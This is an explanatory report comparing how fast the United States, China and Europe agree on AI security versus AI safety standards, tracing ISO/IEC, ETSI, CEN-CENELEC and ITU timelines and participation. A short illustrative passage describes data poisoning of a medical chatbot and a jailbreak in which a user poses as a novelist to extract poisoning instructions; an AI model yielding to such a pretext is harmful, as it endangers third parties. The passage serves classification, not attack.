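# Do rival states agree faster on AI security standards than on AI safety standards, and why?

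## What are AI security and AI safety standards, and how are they agreed?

AI security standards and AI safety standards are technical documents on how organisations should build, run and check artificial intelligence systems. Security standards are meant to protect an AI system, its data and its model from deliberate attack, while safety standards are meant to protect people and society from harm that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone attacks it. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write both kinds. Many of these committees sit under two Geneva organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards institutes. *Small Yards, Big Tents*, by the former US commerce official Kerry (2024), describes how the United States, China and the European Union have all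 made standards part of their AI strategies. The three run their standards systems quite differently.

### Standards, guidance and law

Under ISO and IEC's Guide 2 vocabulary, a document is a standard if its drafters reached consensus on it, a recognised body approved it, and it supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses this definition in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), as do Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on fifty interviews with standards experts. Some scholars prefer a wider definition that includes the rules of industry consortia. The choice of definition affects any comparison of security with safety, because AI companies have also written their own safety frameworks for their most advanced models, and a count of formal standards leaves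 these out.

The same vocabulary defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's view into account, but agreement need not be unanimous. Under the current rule book for both organisations, ISO/IEC (2026), the committee's leaders must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they may record the objection and carry on.

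In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), uses these verbs and rules out "must". A document that contains only recommendations is guidance, and nobody can fail an audit against it. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process, such as risk assessment, but doesn't specify what result its product has to achieve.

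Standards are voluntary until a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract requires them. Governments sometimes refer to a standard directly in legislation, which in effect makes following it a legal duty. The EU also takes a softer approach, using harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited one, a firm that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the matching legal requirements. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, though Roberts and Ziosi point out that the exceptions are broad and that national rules diverge in practice.

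### Security and safety in one system

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. If someone slips false dosage tables into its training data and it starts to recommend double doses of a blood thinner, that is a security failure. ETSI calls this kind of tampering data poisoning and classes it as a type of adversarial attack. If nobody has tampered with the chatbot but it confidently tells a patient that two drugs are safe together when they are not, that is a safety failure. The patient may suffer the same injury either way, but the remedies differ. A standard would require control over who can change the training data to prevent the first failure, and tests of the chatbot's answers, limits on its use, or checks by a pharmacist to prevent the second.

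Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do by the property it breaches: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the information. An outsider breaches it by using the chatbot's answers to reconstruct details of the patients in its training data, an attack known as model inversion. Integrity means nobody has altered the data or the system without permission, and the false dosage tables breach it. Availability means the service works when its users need it, and a flood of automated requests that knocks the chatbot offline breaches it. The mistaken advice about the two drugs need not breach any of these properties, because the chatbot can give it while the records are private, the data are as the developer left them and the service is running.

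In a third case, which is harder to classify, a user poses as a crime novelist and talks the chatbot into explaining how to poison a relative without detection. Practitioners call this a jailbreak, and people in both security and safety treat it as part of their field. It fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, which covers specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes. But the victim is a person outside the system, and the records, the model and the service are all unharmed. The terms overlap too. The same ETSI security standard defines guardrails as constraints on a system's outputs that ensure, among other things, safety, while Roberts and Ziosi list ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known information security standard, among safety standards. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. Any count of security agreements against safety agreements will therefore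 depend somewhat on whether the person counting treats jailbreaks as a security or a safety problem.

### How a draft becomes an ISO/IEC standard

ISO and IEC handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its two most relevant subcommittees are SC 27, which covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, and SC 42, which covers artificial intelligence. SC 27 long predates the present generation of AI. Its standard on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, has recently been through the whole procedure. The standard deals with threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to the ISO abstract reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. Its stated scope is guidance to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate such threats.

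Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post on the blog of a long-time SC 27 member. The public enquiry ended on 9 July 2025, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, 2025). The Serbian institute's catalogue entries cover the final draft (ISS, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026) and publication (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). The table lists these dates next to the stages described in the 2026 rules.

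| Stage | Document | Who decides, and how | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote; four or five of those in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also supply experts | Project began in 2022 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus | – |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair judges whether there is consensus, after 8 to 16 weeks for comments | – |
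| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All national bodies, in a 12-week vote | Enquiry closed July 2025 |
| Approval | Final draft international standard | All national bodies, in a six-week vote with no further technical changes | Reached March 2026 |
| Publication | International standard | ISO and IEC correct remaining errors and publish | 14 October 2026 |

A committee drafts a standard by consensus, but the last two decisions, at the enquiry and approval stages, are made by vote. Participating members, the national bodies that have committed to working actively in the committee, must vote and can lose their status if they don't. Every other national body may vote too. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

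A draft can clear the first threshold and still fail the second. If thirty participating members vote, twenty-one for and nine against, the 70 per cent in favour is enough for the first threshold, but the 30 per cent against is too many for the second. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the nine opponents are only 22.5 per cent of the total and the draft passes. Neither the United States nor China can block a draft alone, so publication does not prove that both voted for it. The EU has no vote, but its twenty-seven member states each have one, and if all of them voted against a draft, they would defeat it unless at least 108 countries voted.

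Projects also have deadlines. Under the older rules for JTC 1 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a committee chose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication, and had to finish its enquiry draft twelve months before the end. A late project could get one extension of up to nine months. A committee without agreement could instead publish a technical specification, a lesser document for subjects still in development, such as the 2024 one on unwanted bias in AI systems. If the committee did nothing, the project lapsed automatically. ISO/IEC 27090 took at least three years and nine months from its start to publication, longer than any of the three tracks, although preliminary work before a project's formal approval does not count towards the limit.

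On 5 October 2026 a single limit replaced the tracks. Projects now have 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to twelve. ISO (2026), in the circular announcing the change, calls this stricter, but the slowest projects can now take longer, because the old maximum was 45 months to publication and the new one is 48 months to the approval stage, before the final vote. Projects also can no longer commit to a faster track. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a post on ISO27001security by an SC 27 member, warns that a national body could deliberately tie up a project it dislikes in side issues until the project is cancelled for missing the deadline. The post gives no example, and its author admits the view is somewhat cynical, but the rules do allow the tactic.

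### Who votes where

Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, cast by a national body that may be private or public. Industry leads the American system under the American National Standards Institute, an independent non-profit, and the government is a convenor and one participant among many. The Standardization Administration of China is a state agency. National bodies appoint experts to the working groups that draft the standards, but these experts formally act in a personal capacity. The secretariats that run the committees' business must also set national positions aside. Kerry notes that representatives of EU member states hold a majority of secretariat posts.

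The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members include both states and companies. Its security study group, SG17, works on AI among other subjects. Companies help draft texts and can take part in approving purely technical ones, but only member states decide on texts with regulatory or policy consequences.

Europe has two routes to AI standards. The first is ETSI, where companies, including those from outside Europe, are direct members and draft AI security standards in a committee called TC SAI. For a full European Standard, national standards bodies then vote as well, and once it passes they must publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ETSI adopted its baseline security requirements for AI on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to meet these duties. The second route is JTC 21, a joint committee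 of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, which writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. European national bodies vote there, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. The United States and China have no vote, but JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC texts, with or without changes, and those texts may include American and Chinese contributions.

China's committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, is part of a state-run system. Under the direction of the Communist Party, ministries and agencies lead the work and organise the participants, mostly companies, who draft the standards. No foreign government has a vote. Of these bodies, only ISO, IEC and the ITU let the United States, China and European countries vote on the same text.

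### The claim and four explanations

Those who claim that the United States, China and Europe agree on AI security standards sooner than on AI safety standards offer four explanations. The first is that a state gains from protecting its own systems against attack, whatever its rivals do. The second is that SC 27 and its ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards gave AI security a ready-made committee and a template. The third is that cybersecurity had built up a stock of tested knowledge before AI needed it. There is some support for this from NIST, which in 2024 listed security and privacy among the topics ready for standardisation, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, among those that still needed foundational work. But NIST also listed risk management and methods of testing AI systems, on which safety standards depend, as ready. The fourth explanation is that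 security raises fewer disputes about political values. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported that international standards bodies struggle with value-laden subjects, but their case was fairness in language models. The interviews are therefore evidence about why some safety standards are hard to agree, but not about whether security standards are any easier.

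## Have AI security standards really been agreed faster?

All four explanations hold only if AI security standards are in fact agreed sooner, and the dates only partly support that. ETSI turned a set of AI security requirements into a full European Standard in eight months. At ISO and IEC, however, the standard on attacks against AI systems took about four years and was published well after documents on AI risk and management. JTC 21, which is writing security and safety standards for the same law, finished its quality management standard first and sent its security and risk management drafts out for enquiry in the same month.

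### The dates

The table lists four documents on security and five on safety and risk. The public draft is the version that goes to national bodies for enquiry, and "prEN" marks a draft European Standard. A dash marks a missing date.

| Document | Kind | Start | Public draft | Publication | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, attacks on AI systems | Security | 2022 | April 2025 | October 2026 | 45 to 57 |
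| ETSI TS 104 223, baseline requirements | Security | – | – | April 2025 | – |
| EN 304 223, the same baseline as a European Standard | Security | April 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | 8 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity for the AI Act | Security | October or November 2024 | May 2026 | Forecast for January 2027 | 26 or 27, if the forecast holds |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management guidance | Safety and risk | – | – | 2023 | – |
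| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | Safety and risk | – | – | December 2023 | – |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety | Safety and risk | – | – | 2024 | – |
| prEN 18228, risk management for the AI Act | Safety and risk | – | May 2026 | Still in development in October 2026 | – |
| EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | Safety and risk | October 2024 | October 2025 | July 2026 | 21 |

"Sooner" can mean that the security standard was published first or that it took less time to complete. A committee that starts late can work quickly and still publish last. The table gives publication dates for most of the documents but durations for only four, and only one of those, EN 18286, is on the safety side.

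The durations are also imprecise, because standards bodies record the start of a project differently. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a catalogue entry at the German standards institute, dates the start of JTC 21's security project to 2 October 2024. Another entry for the same work item, DIN (2026), gives 5 November. For ISO/IEC 27090 only the year is known, which leaves a twelve-month range. For EN 18286, the European Commission asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and the project was approved in October 2024, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack post. The duration is 38 months if counted from the request and 21 if counted from the approval.

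Sources also disagree about when a project ends. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. BSI, the British standards institute, announced its own edition on 23 July in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, puts publication in October. The briefing probably refers to the Commission's citation of the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which happened that month. Taking October as the end would add three months to the project.

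Nine documents are also a small share of the total. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counted 44 published standards from SC 42 and 48 more in development as of July 2026. For JTC 21, it counted 18 published and 35 in development. The nine cases show that security standards are not always agreed faster, but they can't establish a typical speed for either security or safety standards.

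### ISO and IEC published on risk first

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, published its guidance on managing AI risks, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2023 and its management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that December. In 2024 it added ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, which covers protective functions such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when someone steps too close. SC 27 published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, thirty-four months after ISO/IEC 42001.

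The two votes by national bodies take less than five months together, a small part of the time SC 27 needed. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to a catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC project. The enquiry opened about thirteen months later. After it closed, SC 27 took eight months to produce the final draft, and publication came seven months after that.

SC 27 also changed the standard's scope. The committee draft offered guidance on "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published standard covers "security threats and compromises", according to the Serbian institute (ISS), which lists it under SC 27. An AI system can fail without any attacker, so the new wording moved the document away from safety. The published text largely leaves out accidental causes such as bugs and design flaws, according to ISO27001security. Experts may have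 spent some of the thirteen months settling this boundary, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The order of publication may partly reflect how the documents depend on each other. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 draws on ISO/IEC 42001 for its advice on detecting and mitigating attacks, and on ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard AI vocabulary, for its account of the attacks' consequences. SC 27 therefore had some reason to let SC 42 publish first, even if security was no harder to agree on.

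A defender of the claim could object that SC 42's early documents are not really safety standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and JTC 21 does not plan to use it to show compliance with the AI Act. EN 18286 is the candidate for the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run for JTC 21. Technical reports such as TR 5469 contain no requirements. SC 42 was still developing a fuller series on functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in July 2026, so security standards came first if only that series counts as a safety standard.

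This objection also applies to ISO/IEC 27090, which is guidance too. A test strict enough to exclude SC 42's guidance would also exclude SC 27's, leaving neither committee with a finished standard to compare. If guidance counts, SC 42's work on risk came first by about three years. However, this comparison lacks start dates for the SC 42 projects, so they may have taken just as long as ISO/IEC 27090 and simply begun earlier.

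### ETSI's fast upgrade

The best evidence that AI security standards have been agreed faster comes from ETSI. Its committee TC SAI completed its baseline security requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025. That was eighteen days before the due date in its catalogue entry. In September the committee put forward a draft of the same requirements as a full European Standard. The public enquiry ended on 30 November, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 eight days later.

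Those eight months were spent upgrading an existing text and don't include the time it took to write the original. Both versions have the same thirteen principles under the same headings, from raising staff awareness of threats to disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life, and TC SAI had based them on existing good practice. The most visible change is in the status of 21 documents from other organisations, including ISO/IEC 27001. The technical specification listed them as necessary for applying it, while the European Standard, as the ETSI draft shows, lists them only as useful background. Companies and national bodies had already seen the main text before they had to vote on it, so they had much less to negotiate than a committee writing a new standard.

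ETSI's procedure also saves time by combining the public enquiry and the vote in one stage, whereas ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC normally hold a second vote after the enquiry. A safety standard developed at ETSI would also save time this way. The case shows that Europeans can agree quickly on a voluntary security baseline, but the table has no ETSI safety standard to compare it with, so it can't show how much of the speed is due to the subject and how much to the organisation.

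### Three AI Act standards in one committee

JTC 21's drafts on security, risk management and quality management allow a fairer comparison. The Commission asked for all three in the same request under the same law, and the same European national bodies vote on them. But WG 5 writes the security draft, and WG 2 writes the other two.

The security draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model go wrong. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) describes how a provider should identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The quality standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's internal procedures as a whole. If the company behind the hospital chatbot applied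 all three, it would use the security standard against the false dosage tables, the risk standard against mistaken advice about two drugs, and the quality standard to make sure its staff did both.

All three started under the same unrealistic timetable. The Commission made its request in May 2023, fourteen months before the EU published the final text of the AI Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The projects on security and quality management formally began only in October or November 2024, about six months before that deadline. JTC 21 missed both the original deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

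The security draft then fell further behind schedule than the quality management draft. JTC 21 was due to send the quality management draft to enquiry by 10 September 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and did so on 30 October, seven weeks late. It was due to send the security draft by 27 August 2025 and did so on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The quality management draft took about twelve months from the start of the project to enquiry, and the security draft took eighteen or nineteen.

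The risk management standard was slow too. In June 2025, two WG 2 drafts went to an internal committee ballot and received "a substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Late that year, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the risk management draft should follow the quality management draft into enquiry "soon". WG 2 finalised the risk management draft in December and sent it to the Commission for review, but its enquiry did not open until May 2026, the same month as the security draft's.

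### The October 2025 decision and the votes

By October 2025 the delays were serious enough for the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC to intervene. At a meeting from 14 to 16 October, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They also allowed drafts with a positive enquiry vote to be published without the usual formal vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next edition. The boards hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

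The boards had already decided on 30 September that any new JTC 21 project without a direct link to the Commission's request would wait until the enquiries were complete, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. At its Copenhagen plenary, the committee then received a new calendar with strict time limits on resolving comments, according to the newsletter's December issue.

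The first draft that could have skipped the formal vote failed to qualify. When the enquiry on quality management closed in January 2026, too few national members had voted in favour, and the result weighted by population also fell short. Participants had sent in 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared answers, and JTC 21 planned a five-day meeting in London in early March for requests to reconsider them, ETUC reported. The formal vote closed with approval on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists 2 December as the due date for that step. Approval therefore came twenty weeks after the failed enquiry vote and almost six months before the due date.

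CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 in July as the first standard supporting the AI Act. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, so providers who follow it are now presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. ISO and IEC happened to publish ISO/IEC 27090 on the same day.

The security and risk management drafts have not got that far. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote in a JTC 21 enquiry, so both votes should have ended around late July or August 2026. In Germany, the public could comment on the security draft until 15 July (DIN, 2026). The European catalogue entry for the security draft still shows no result and lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research described all the requested standards except EN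 18286 as still in development. Until the results of both enquiries are known, nobody can say whether security met less opposition than risk management.

Some other safety drafts in JTC 21 are further behind. In February 2026 the committee was still revising its drafts on bias and dataset quality, both of which were behind its work on security. It aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before any public enquiry. However, by July 2026 JTC 21 had already published EN 18274, a standard on the skills that professional AI ethicists need. EN 18274 is not strictly a safety standard, but it shows that the committee can finish work on an openly ethical subject before its work on security.

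The security draft may have been late because WG 5 had too few experts or a harder text to write, rather than because the draft was disputed. WG 5 had to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate, while the risk management draft requires providers to set their own criteria and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". But anyone applying the risk management draft also needs another JTC 21 standard, prEN 18229-1, which was unfinished and whose subject matter the committee had divided among three parts by July 2026. The security draft had no such obstacle, since it does not formally depend on any other document, yet it reached enquiry no earlier.

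### The postponement of the AI Act's duties

The EU eventually changed the AI Act's timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for amending the Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the conformity assessment system. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the final version (European Union, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to a copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) on a website about the Act.

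Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The security standard was among the standards that weren't ready, so the postponement isn't an example of safety work holding back a finished security standard.

### What an explanation has to account for

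Agreement on security was faster at ETSI, where members upgraded a voluntary baseline they had already written. At ISO and IEC, security standards came later than comparable guidance on risk. In JTC 21, they came later than quality management standards and no earlier than risk management standards. The subject alone does not easily explain this pattern. If states agree on AI security because they all want protected systems, or because cybersecurity is well understood and raises few disputes about values, JTC 21's security draft should have benefited as much as ETSI's baseline did.

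Who votes cannot explain much of the difference between the two European cases either, since national standards bodies vote on full European Standards from both ETSI and JTC 21. They approved ETSI's text within about three months of seeing the draft, while JTC 21 took a year and a half to produce a security draft they could vote on. The two documents differ in how much text existed at the start, how the organisation runs its votes, how specific the requirements are, and what the legal consequences are for companies. Any of these could matter more than whether the subject is security or safety.

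## Are the parties that agree really rivals?

The dates show how long each agreement took but not who made it. We learn little about how fast rivals can agree when the United States settles a security text with its allies, or when South Korea and China write one with almost no American contributions. American and Chinese specialists work side by side on both AI security and AI safety standards. No case below shows the American and Chinese governments both approving an AI security text.

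### SG17's June 2026 meeting

SG17, the ITU's security study group, is an obvious place to look for agreement between governments because its members include states. It met in Geneva from 1 to 10 June 2026, with 410 participants from 54 countries. A much narrower group submitted the written proposals, which the ITU calls contributions. The table compares the counts in ITU (2026) for this meeting with those in ITU (2025) for the previous one.

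| Origin of contributions | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| China | 84.5 | 72.6 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 18.5 |
| India | 12 | 11 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 10 |
| EU member states | 6.5 | 3 |
| United States | 4 | 1 |
| Russia | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 19 | 26.6 |
| Total | 221 | 221 |

South Korea and China together supplied 68 per cent of the June contributions. The United States sent one, Russia none, and the whole EU three. The fractional counts presumably come from joint proposals, which the ITU seems to divide between the countries involved.

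These counts cover all of SG17's work, from 5G networks to electric-car charging, so the American share on AI alone could be higher or lower. A delegation can also comment on other countries' drafts without submitting any of its own. Some American companies have also become more interested, and Amazon was among the new members SG17 reported in December. Still, two countries submit two-thirds of SG17's proposals, so its standards are weak evidence of agreement among the United States, China and Europe.

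On the last day of the June meeting SG17 "determined" X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems, which means it judged the draft ready for governments to consider. The document covers six stages of a system's life, from planning to operation and maintenance, and adds detailed requirements to the high-level advice in ISO/IEC 27090. The work programme entry, ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), lists four supporting members, all Korean: the government, a university, a research institute and the national internet security agency. China Telecom also took part in the drafting, and in February 2024 it submitted a new version jointly with the same Korean university, Soonchunhyang, listed as ITU's *Revised baseline text for X.sr-ai* (2024). South Korea is an American ally, so this is cooperation across a political divide, but neither the United States nor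 any EU country is among the document's supporting members.

The ITU can approve such a text in two ways. It uses the quicker one for documents without policy or regulatory implications, which, according to ITU (2022), don't need formal consultation of member states. X.2211 is going through the traditional procedure, which includes that consultation. SG17 uses the traditional procedure by default for new work under its question on AI security, so the choice doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found this draft politically sensitive.

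X.2211 had not been approved when the ITU last updated its entry, on 15 October 2026. SG17's next full meeting starts on 18 January 2027. Most texts that reach this stage are approved. SG17 determined twelve in December 2025, and the ITU put a batch of them to governments in February in *TSB Circular 104* (2026). Eleven came up for a decision in June, and all were approved except a set of guidelines on digital watermarking. Approval of X.2211 would be much better evidence of agreement between rivals if the United States had replied in favour than if it had simply not objected.

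### Two texts from November 2023

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published AI security guidelines without China on 27 November 2023, four weeks after the British government hosted China and the United States at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, calls the guidelines the first of their kind to be "agreed globally".

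Agencies from eighteen countries endorsed them:

- **Europe:** the United Kingdom, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Poland
- **The Americas:** the United States, Canada and Chile
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea
- **The Middle East and Africa:** Israel and Nigeria

China, Russia and India are not on the list of endorsers. Most of the other countries on it are allies or close partners of the United States. The American endorsers included the National Security Agency and the FBI, and a Chinese agency would have been an unlikely partner for either. The NCSC doesn't say whether it asked China, so we can't tell from the list whether Beijing refused. These guidelines, which later security standards drew on, began as an agreement among friendly governments.

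China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. Its signatories resolved to identify shared risks, build policies to address them and support an international network of safety research. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) quotes China's vice-minister of science and technology as ready to help build an international governance framework.

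Of the two texts, both rivals accepted only the safety declaration that month. It was much easier to accept than the security guidelines because it contains no technical requirements and allows for approaches that "may differ based on national circumstances". The guidelines gave developers practical advice on design, development, deployment and maintenance. Neither document is a standard in the ISO sense. The comparison therefore doesn't show that safety standards are easier to agree on, but it does show that the 2023 guidelines don't count as a security agreement between rivals.

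### Where Americans and Chinese work on the same security texts

There is much better evidence of cooperation in SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee that produced ISO/IEC 27090. *Important points from Working group and plenary meetings of JTC 1/SC 27*, a note from India's standards bureau (BIS), lists the meetings planned for 2025, with a spring round in Virginia and a tentative autumn round in Kunming, China.

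SC 27's working group on security evaluation and testing, WG 3, met in Kunming from 8 to 12 September 2025, with TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, as host. The group's decisions, recorded in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025* (2025), were unanimous. One decision appointed the editors of ISO/IEC 25959, which covers how to rate the difficulty of attacks on deep-learning systems. A Japanese expert leads the project, with one American and two Chinese experts among his co-editors. Another decision put an American in charge of revising the standard on disclosing software vulnerabilities, with a Chinese co-editor.

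More than thirty foreign experts from SC 27 and a related committee, including Americans, Britons, Germans and French, then attended TC260's own conference in Kunming, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* (2025). SESEC is a project partly funded by the European Commission that follows standardisation in China. The chair of SC 27 gave one of the main speeches at the conference.

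People from rival countries cooperated here, though they had not yet agreed on much of substance. Most of the WG 3 decisions were procedural, such as appointing editors or circulating drafts. The group had just asked the editors of ISO/IEC 25959 for a first working draft, and comments on it were due in January 2026. Disputes can still arise later, when national bodies vote.

Participants from rival states were working together even earlier at ETSI. When its group on securing AI chose its first leaders in January 2020, the chair came from the British company BT, the first vice-chair from the NCSC and the second from Huawei (ETSI, 2020). The NCSC, which later led the 2023 guidelines without China, was therefore sharing the group's leadership with a Chinese company.

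The Huawei expert, Li Tieyan, and Alec Brusilovsky are still vice-chairs of TC SAI, the committee that succeeded the earlier group, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brusilovsky worked for the American company InterDigital when he became a vice-chair of the earlier group, according to MyChesCo's *InterDigital's Alec Brusilovsky Elected Vice Chair of the ETSI Industry Specification Group*. ETSI as a whole has more than 900 member organisations from over sixty countries. Chinese and American companies could therefore influence the draft of EN 304 223, but the formal agreement was European because national standards organisations cast the final vote, according to the announcement reprinted in TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*.

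Western companies also take part in Chinese standards work. TC260 set up a working group on AI security at its spring conference in 2026, where Li spoke. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists him as Huawei's chief AI security expert. The working group has 89 member organisations, including Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary, an Amazon Web Services company in Beijing, and the Chinese arms of Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The group is working on two mandatory standards, so companies that sell AI in China have a strong commercial reason to join. Membership gives them a chance to influence Chinese rules, but it doesn't commit the US government to anything or show that the companies agree with the rules.

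### The World Digital Technology Academy

The most direct collaboration between American and Chinese AI companies took place outside the established standards bodies. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation founded in Geneva in 2023, published two standards on testing the security of generative AI in April 2024 and a third, on supply chains, that September.

The first, WDTA's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), lists everyone who worked on it. The working group's co-chairs came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The thirteen lead authors include people from Nvidia, Meta and NIST, but nobody from a Chinese technology company. Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group, iFLYTEK and OPPO each supplied one of the 24 reviewers, and others came from Google, Microsoft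 and Amazon. So people from both countries worked on the standard, but mostly Americans wrote it and the Chinese companies reviewed it.

Chen and Feng (2024) reported in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* that Ant, Tencent and Baidu worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on the supply-chain standard. The standard covers risks such as data leaks and tampering with models. Chen and Feng describe experts from both countries drafting and reviewing it, but don't specify who drafted and who reviewed.

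These texts appeared within about seventeen months of the WDTA's founding, far faster than SC 27 finished ISO/IEC 27090. But they did not need the support of national standards bodies, and listing a company as an author's employer doesn't bind that company to follow the text, let alone its government. The first standard also includes tests for false, toxic and unethical answers even when nobody has attacked the system, so if it counts as rivals agreeing on security, it is partly an agreement on safety too.

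### SC 42 is mixed too

All this cooperation doesn't support the claim, because rivals also sit together on safety committees. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI, includes both Americans and Chinese. Its April 2026 plenary in Singapore drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including the United States, China, Germany and France, according to Indiplomacy (2026). Items for discussion included a Singaporean proposal on how to test generative AI, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

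SC 27 doesn't seem to draw a wider range of countries than SC 42. Its plenary in April 2019 had 83 delegates from 31 of its 48 participating members, and about 280 people attended its working groups, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan* (2019). Those figures are seven years older than SC 42's and may have been counted differently, so they can't show which committee draws more countries today.

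More than a hundred Chinese experts are active in SC 42. They chair two of its five main working groups and have led six published documents, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Some of these documents, such as one on measuring how accurately a system classifies data, have little to do with safety. But another covers the controllability of automated AI systems, and Chinese experts are now leading work on guidance about the risks of generative AI (ISO/IEC TS 25568).

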